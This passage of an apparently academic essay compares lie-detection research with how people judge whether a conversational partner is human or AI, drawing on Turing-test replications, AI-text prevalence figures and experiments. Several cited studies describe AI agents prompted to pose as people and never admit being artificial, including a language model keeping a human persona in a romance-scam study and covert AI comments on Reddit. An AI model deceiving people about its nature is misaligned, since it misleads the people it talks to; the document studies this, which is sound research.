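| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Five post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to 56,000 |
| OLMo 3 Think (post-trained) | 1.21 | 3.4 |

The base models adjusted too little for the stated share, and all but one of the post-trained models adjusted too much. The order of the wording also affected the size of the shift. When Laubrock rewrote the sentence to give the human share first instead of the AI share, the shift for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61, although the information was the same.

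Part of the overreaction comes from post-trained models giving more extreme probabilities in general, which also makes their answers vary more from one text to another. Relative to that variation, the stated share moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. The gap is much smaller on this measure but remains in most cases.

Laubrock treats ln 16 as a reference point and does not say that a sensible judge must match it. The probability a model assigns to the word "AI" may not be a belief about the text. When the true share keeps changing, a judge may also do well to give less weight to a figure that could be out of date.

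Changing the stated share of AI witnesses mainly shifted the models' thresholds. Raising it from 20 to 80 percent moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. A model's c therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. GPT-4o leaned strongly towards "human" with a prompt that, as far as the published instructions show, gave no share. Telling it that 64 percent of the witnesses were AI could have removed or even reversed this lean.

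### People taken for machines

The readers in the replication took 27 percent of the real people for AIs. An ideal judge with their skill would have made that mistake with 68 percent of them, because AI witnesses were so common in the replication. The readers' mistakes about real people therefore don't show that they were too suspicious. Such mistakes show excessive suspicion only if they are more frequent than is justified by the share of AI witnesses and by how serious each kind of mistake is.

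Suspicion is harder to assess outside the laboratory, because the text's author may be unknown. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* examines Amazon reviews that raise the question and notes that the accusations could come from readers who recognise AI writing, readers who cannot, or both. People who use language models daily for their own writing are good at spotting AI writing.

A crisis helpline in India provides a clearer case, because its trained counsellors were people working without AI assistance. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 of the helpline's WhatsApp conversations for clients who suspected they were talking to an AI. They found 1,157, or 1.5 percent. The share rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025.

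Almost all of these suspicions must have been wrong. Shah and colleagues cannot fully rule out that a few counsellors used AI against the rules, and some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many conversations. But suspicion tripled in ten months while the share of AI counsellors at the service stayed close to zero. Clients must have brought new expectations from elsewhere, unless the counsellors had started to write differently.

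The suspicions often followed an unanswered question, a repetitive or impersonal reply, or a long delay. Shah and colleagues note that counsellors may respond this way when they handle several chats at once or have to follow a safety script. So the clients noticed real features of the conversation but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

A rate of 1.5 percent is not high, and a client who does not know how the helpline works may reasonably ask whether the counsellor is human. The rate is also a minimum, because it leaves out clients who had doubts but kept quiet. Mistaking a counsellor for an AI is unusually harmful here, because someone in distress may stop talking to a person who could help. When counsellors gave reassurance, 55 percent of clients became less suspicious. When they instead steered the conversation back to the client's problem, about half pressed the question, became frustrated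 or left.

Other evidence is anecdotal. *RealityTest (2026)* collected Reddit discussions, including one about call-centre workers who are tired of people mistaking them for AI.

In most everyday reading, people seem to suspect AI too little. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) studied how people judge the senders of written messages. Molnar describes the work in an article for Katie Couric Media, *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. More than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. Some were told nothing about the source, while others were told that it was a person, an AI, or possibly either. Most people, including those who used AI for their own writing, did not consider that a personal message might come from an AI.

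Groh and colleagues found something similar when they asked 200 people only what came to mind after each political speech. People voiced suspicion about 7.3 percent of the fabricated transcripts and 4.8 percent of the real ones. Some participants had first watched an obviously fake video, which raised suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 percentage points across all formats. It also raised suspicion of fabricated speeches by 7.4 points, though that increase could be due to chance. The video apparently made people warier without making them much better at telling real speeches from fabricated ones.

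These results suggest that many people have no settled prior about AI. They hardly consider the possibility of AI until something prompts them to, and then they may overestimate how likely it is.

Expectations have probably changed over time too. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries (2023)*, more than 3,000 people judged texts, images and recordings, half of them AI-generated. In every country, participants thought most samples were human-made. People doing the same task today may expect more AI, but newer AI samples are also harder to recognise, so comparing the verdicts alone could not show how much expectations have changed.

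### How much online text is AI-written

A reader who wants a realistic prior could start from measurements of online text, but these vary widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content (2026)* estimates that nearly 25 percent of web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on a sample of more than 5 million pages and accounts for detection errors. AI text was more common on English-language pages than on others, and less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones. It was most common on the pages least central in the web's network of links.

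Fortune (2026) reports a much lower figure from the Pew Research Center, which found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. The two figures need not conflict, because the samples differ and a page can contain some AI text without showing significant signs of AI authorship. Pew's figure for five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, was about 2 percent, so some of the pages flagged in both years may be false alarms.

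Fortune also cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare that put bots' share of search requests at 61.9 percent. This measures traffic, and a bot that fetches a page has not written anything on it, so the figure is almost no help in judging whether a person wrote a given post.

For social media, the best-known numbers come from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. According to PPC Land, they cover 1,002,627 posts that users of its browser extension came across and agreed to share. Pangram counted each post once and left out any under 50 words. The Decoder gives the share of posts that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026:

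| Platform | 50 to 250 words (%) | Over 250 words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30 | 41 |
| Medium | 28 | 31 |
| X | 9 | 29 |
| Reddit | 3 | 13 |
| Substack | 12 | 10 |

The average AI share across everything Pangram scanned was 13.8 percent, but that figure depends on which sites the extension's users visit. LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts and nearly two-thirds of the AI content. People who install an AI detector may also read different things from everyone else.

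The measured share of AI text depends as much on the definition as on the platform. On X, 29 percent of long posts were fully AI-generated, but close to half were either generated or assisted by AI. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited them, instead of sorting them into AI and human. Authors in the United States averaged 0.49. This does not mean that AI wrote half of their posts, because a post that a person drafted and an AI polished also scores above zero. An author's posts received slightly more reactions and comments when their AI score was higher, so the share of AI text may be higher among popular posts than among all posts.

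Replies are closer to conversation than posts are, and most seem to be written by humans. Pangram classified 98 percent of Reddit replies as human-written. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT (2026)* examined 223,775 Reddit comments and found that AI text had not increased faster in communities where people seek information than in other communities. That comparison does not measure how common AI comments are, because AI text could have increased equally in both groups.

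These figures are the wrong prior for a Turing test because they describe texts, whereas a judge has to decide whether a person or an AI is taking part in the conversation. A person who asks a chatbot to improve a post is still a person, and one automated account can produce thousands of posts. The detectors used for LinkedIn and for Pangram's survey also need at least 50 words, which is longer than most chat messages. In an experiment, the researchers choose the share of AI witnesses, so online figures don't help a judge estimate it.

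A single prior for the whole internet would work badly even for someone who reads only posts and replies. Suppose a reader has a d' of 0.7 and both mistakes are equally bad. Based on Pangram's figures, the ideal c would be about −0.5 for a long LinkedIn post and −5.6 for a Reddit reply. At −5.6, the reader would answer "human" whatever the reply looked like. If the reader instead kept the habits of the students in the replication, 58 percent of their "AI" verdicts would be right on long LinkedIn posts, but only 4 percent on Reddit replies.

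## Where the comparison with lying holds and where it fails

The strong claim is that truth bias causes people to accept AI witnesses as human. This requires that judges start by accepting the witness as a person, that the AI do nothing to make them doubt it, and that they accept it through the same process that makes them believe liars. The first two conditions hold fairly well when nobody has mentioned AI, but neither holds in a Turing test, even before the conversation starts. The third has little support in either setting.

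### What a disguised AI shares with a liar

An AI that poses as a person makes false statements about itself. Rathi and colleagues gave every GPT-4o witness in the replication a suggested name and location. A judge who believes a witness's account of its life has to conclude that the witness is a person, so truth bias could lead directly to a "human" verdict.

Readers' verdicts probably don't often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. The AI witnesses MINIMAL and TIKTOK had the same invented details and the same aim of passing as human, but they wrote differently. Readers judged MINIMAL human 30 percent of the time and TIKTOK 84 percent. They also rejected 27 percent of the real people, whose accounts of themselves were mostly true.

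Judges stop accepting a machine as human when it is as obvious as ELIZA, much as a contradiction can make a listener stop believing a speaker. The comparison holds here, but it is weak evidence of a shared cause, because any judge who paid attention to the evidence would reject ELIZA. Both tasks also leave judges unsure about many cases. Something other than the evidence then has to settle the answer, so judges in both tasks can be biased toward one answer.

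### Before anyone mentions AI

The instructions for a Turing test serve as a third-party warning and also inform the judge that the witness may have a hidden goal. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists both among the triggers for suspicion in truth-default theory, so the judge has reason to be suspicious before the conversation begins. A passive default therefore cannot be the whole cause of the lean toward answering "human" in these tests. To find out what people assume by default, researchers have to avoid mentioning AI to them.

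Zhu and Molnar did this with one group of readers in an experiment with 647 Americans. Each participant read an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or job application, and rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence.

The average rating, in standardised units, was 0.39 when participants thought Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they thought an AI had. If people who are unsure blend these two impressions according to how likely they think each source is, their rating shows how much they suspect AI:

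implied probability of AI = (their rating − human rating) / (AI rating − human rating)

The group that knew the author could be a human or an AI gave an average rating of 0.13, which implies a probability of about 19 percent that the author was an AI. The group that knew nothing gave 0.43, slightly above the rating for a human author, which implies a probability of zero. Mentioning AI was enough to raise suspicion, the same pattern that truth-default theory describes for lies.

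The remaining 81 percent is not necessarily a bias. Participants guessed that about 32 percent of Americans use AI at least weekly to write or edit messages, so one email in five is a plausible estimate. The calculation would also give too low a figure if people were reluctant to think badly of Alex. Alex was a person in every version of the story, so participants had to consider who had written the words but never whether the sender was a person.

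### Teammates, romance scams and Reddit

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work in groups of three, some of which included one or two hidden AI agents. Each group chatted by text for ten minutes about a survival exercise, a moral dilemma or a film plot. The researchers prompted the agents to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being artificial.

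Participants knew only that they would be working with other participants. After the chat, they rated how human each teammate seemed and then chose "Human", "AI" or "Not sure".

| Teammate | "Human" (%) | "AI" (%) | "Not sure" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 56 | 28 | 17 |
| AI agent | 52 | 32 | 16 |

Among the verdicts that named one or the other, participants called 66.9 percent of the people and 62.3 percent of the AI agents human. With "human" as the signal,

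d' = 0.437 − 0.312 = 0.12

c = −(0.437 + 0.312) / 2 = −0.37

Yan and colleagues also report a d' of 0.12, with a plausible range that just includes zero. They call the lean towards "human" slight, but they measure it with β, the likelihood ratio at the judge's threshold. β is always close to 1 when d' is close to zero, however far the judge leans. Measured by c, the lean is about twice the typical lean in lie detection.

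Participants had no warning during the conversations that a teammate might be an AI, but the questions that followed raised the possibility. They had to rate each teammate's humanness and then saw "AI" among the possible answers. The film-plot task may have raised it earlier, because its prompt was about artificial general intelligence. Participants also judged more than a quarter of the real people to be AIs, so many of them did not keep assuming that everyone was human. The study shows how people judge a conversation in which they had no reason to test anyone, which differs slightly from what they assume if nobody asks.

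*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the sequence that truth-default theory describes. It examines romance-baiting, a scam in which a fraudster builds a relationship by message before exploiting it. Participants talked to a human partner and a language model without knowing that one of them was an AI. They trusted the model more, although both partners followed the same instructions. Some participants briefly doubted that the model was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but it maintained its persona and they continued to trust it. Levine's theory also says that listeners go back to believing when a trigger is too weak.

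Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a language model, 20 of 22 participants identified it correctly. They must have noticed differences that they had not used in their earlier judgments. But the announcement also turned the question into a forced choice, in which a tendency to answer "human" has no effect. Before that, participants may never have considered whether their partner was an AI, or they may have wondered and given the partner the benefit of the doubt.

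Covert experiments on the public are less informative. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* notes that the researchers used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes their draft paper as saying that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

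The Reddit experiment shows that AI comments can go unchallenged for months, but not how many readers believed that a person had written them. People can have suspicions without posting them, and the forum has extensive rules to keep discussions civil, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* criticises the researchers for not controlling for bots, trolls or deleted posts. Some of the users who raised no concerns may have been bots.

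### Statements and their sources

A lie is a kind of statement, whereas authorship is about who or what produced the statement, so a person can lie and everything an AI says can be true. This difference is easy to miss in most Turing tests because people and AIs both present themselves as people. The table shows what would happen if some of them claimed to be AIs.

| Witness | Claims to be | Verdict if the judge believes the claim | Verdict if the judge leans towards "human" |
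|---|---|---|---|
| Person | a person | human | human |
| AI | a person | human | human |
| Person | an AI | AI | human |
| AI | an AI | AI | human |

Truth bias and human-verdict bias favour the same answer when the witness claims to be human (the first two rows) and opposite answers when the witness claims to be an AI (the last two). Jones and Bergen's public game included some cases from the third row, because a few human witnesses pretended to be AIs for fun. An experimenter could separate the two biases by having half of the people and half of the AIs claim to be AIs, but the results might be hard to interpret because judges could take the claim as a joke.

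Liars and AIs also show different signs. Some signs of lying, such as tension and a shortage of detail, plausibly come from the effort of hiding the truth. An AI's signs come from how it produces text, and they would be there even if everything it wrote were true. In the groups with one AI and two people, Yan and colleagues found that the AI used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and a more varied vocabulary.

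These traces were strong evidence. A statistical model trained on features of the chats identified the AI in 95 percent of those groups, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and it did just as well without timing information. Participants made little use of these features and misread at least one. They were less likely to suspect teammates who wrote in a conversational style, although that style was more typical of the AIs after controlling for other features. Conversational style was therefore a reversed cue, like those that misled readers of online profiles.

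People judging lies, by contrast, mostly have only weak cues. A bias towards answering "human" cannot explain why participants could barely tell AI from human in chats that contained so much evidence.

### Which causes of truth bias could apply

Street's account of truth bias, in which judges guess from experience when the evidence is poor, is the easiest to apply to AI conversations. Most people have talked with far more people than convincing AIs, so "human" is a sensible guess. But expecting a human is separate from expecting honesty, since someone could learn that chatbots are common without coming to think that people lie more often. Even if judges guess in the same way in both tasks, they rely on different knowledge, and truth bias does not cause them to answer "human".

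The lean towards "human" in the teammate study may also come from more than guessing. According to Street, the lean towards "truth" in lie detection shrinks or disappears when judges can say that they are unsure. Yan and colleagues offered that option, and participants used it for 16 percent of their verdicts, but the remaining verdicts still leaned strongly towards "human". The study had no group that was forced to choose, so we can't tell how much larger the lean would have been without the option.

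Gilbert's account fits these judgments poorly, because someone reading a transcript has plenty of time to reject what they first believed. Under his account, interrogators should lean further towards "human" than readers do, because they have to think of the next question while reading the last answer, but in the replication interrogators did not lean further.

The idea of the tormented liar has a closer counterpart in Turing tests, where judges seem to compare witnesses with a stereotype of an AI that is formal, polite and perfect at grammar. A persona prompt helps a machine avoid the stereotype, while a person who writes formally may fit it, just as an honest but anxious speaker can look like a liar. In both tasks, mistaken ideas about what to look for can mislead judges even if they have no general readiness to trust.

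The social risk of accusing someone explains little of the lean toward "human" in a Turing test, because the reader accuses nobody to their face and the witness never learns the verdict. Outside the laboratory, an accusation can offend. *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) describes "Did AI write that?" as a new online insult. Reluctance to insult people could help explain the silence on Reddit, where voicing a suspicion would have meant accusing another user in public.

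### Talking to the witness

In lie detection, people who talk to a sender are more inclined to believe them than people who only watch. *Accuracy of deception judgments* reports a gap of 10 percentage points, or 5 after adjusting for other differences between the studies. In direct comparisons, the gap was 0.26 standard deviations. In the controlled experiments, people who talked to the sender were no better at telling lies from truths than those who only watched.

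If the acceptance of AI witnesses worked in the same way, readers should answer "human" less often than interrogators. In the replication, readers answered "human" slightly more often, by about 4 percentage points on an even mixture. If all the verdicts were independent, the plausible range for the true difference would run from almost nothing to about 9 points more for the readers. The real range is probably wider because each student judged many conversations, but it would have to be more than twice as wide to include even the adjusted 5-point gap in the predicted direction.

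Interrogators may differ from ordinary conversation partners because their job is to expose the witness. Participants in the teammate study were instead cooperating with the people and AIs they later judged. They judged about 65 percent of the teammates they classified to be human, which happens to match the figure for conversation partners in lie detection. Cooperation might therefore raise acceptance in both cases. But the study had no onlookers, so it can't show whether people who only read the chats would have been more suspicious.

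Several experiments have found that people seem more honest when they are asked to say more about their answers, whether or not they are lying. Researchers call this the probing effect. One explanation was that speakers notice the listener's doubts and try harder to look honest.

Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, tested this by keeping the speakers' behaviour the same. They filmed students defending true and false answers to a questionnaire while an interviewer asked each one to say more. They edited the soundtrack so that viewers heard a neutral, supportive or hostile question, or no question. The 337 viewers still rated the speakers as more honest when they heard a question, so the effect must have come from the viewers. The third of their three studies supported the idea that people use a rule of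 thumb that makes a speaker more believable simply for having been questioned.

The probing effect makes the comparison between readers and interrogators less decisive. It applies to people who watch the questioning as well as those who ask the questions, and a reader of a Turing test transcript sees every question the interrogator asked. The effect alone should therefore make both groups lean similarly, which is roughly what the replication found. The replication is evidence against a special effect of being the witness's conversation partner, but not against every form of the parallel with lie detection.

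Questioning might even cause some of the lean towards "human", because witnesses in a Turing test always face questions. Researchers could test this by showing some readers only the witness's messages. Readers of online profiles, who saw no questions, called 54 percent of the profiles human, compared with 60 percent for readers of transcripts, but the texts and the AI systems differed too much for a fair comparison. Levine limits the effect to mere questioning, as opposed to strategic questions, so it also depends on what the interrogator asks.

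### The best case for the parallel

In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI, beginning with students who use references an AI invented. The essay concerns people's vulnerability to misinformation when nothing prompts them to doubt it, and it treats fact-checking as the best way to assess accuracy. But fact-checking an accurate message would not reveal whether a person or an AI wrote it.

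Yan and colleagues extend the theory to the speaker's identity, arguing that people presume a fluent partner is human, as they presume a speaker is honest, until something makes them suspicious. A supporter of the parallel could add that Turing tests are poorly suited to detecting this presumption because their instructions remove it. The modest lean toward judging partners human that remains would then be weak evidence of how readily people accept AIs as human in daily life.

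This version can also explain why people miss good evidence. Someone who suspects nothing has no reason to look for signs of AI or to ask a revealing question. The teammates had a d' of only 0.12, compared with 0.81 for the interrogators in the replication, who knew they might be talking to a machine. Participants in the romance-baiting study did well once they knew one partner was an AI. However, these experiments used different AI systems. A direct test would have to give all participants the same kind of conversation and warn only half of them beforehand.

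Such a test could show that people presume their partner is human, but not that truth bias is the reason. Zhu and Molnar describe an earlier study in which people judged how risky it was for someone to dine indoors during the COVID-19 pandemic. When nobody mentioned vaccination, people rated the risk as low as they did for someone they knew to be vaccinated. They became more critical when researchers prompted them to consider vaccination, even without giving them any information about it. These judgements did not involve believing a speaker. People may likewise overlook AI because they seldom consider possibilities that nothing brings to mind.

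In the teammate study, Yan and colleagues made some AI agents supportive and others contrarian. Participants trusted the supportive agents more (5.57 out of 7, compared with 4.87). If a general readiness to trust led people to answer "human", the supportive agents should also have been harder to tell from people. In groups with one AI and two people, d' was −0.07 for supportive agents and 0.02 for contrarian ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small, and each d' value has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the study could have missed a modest effect of trust.
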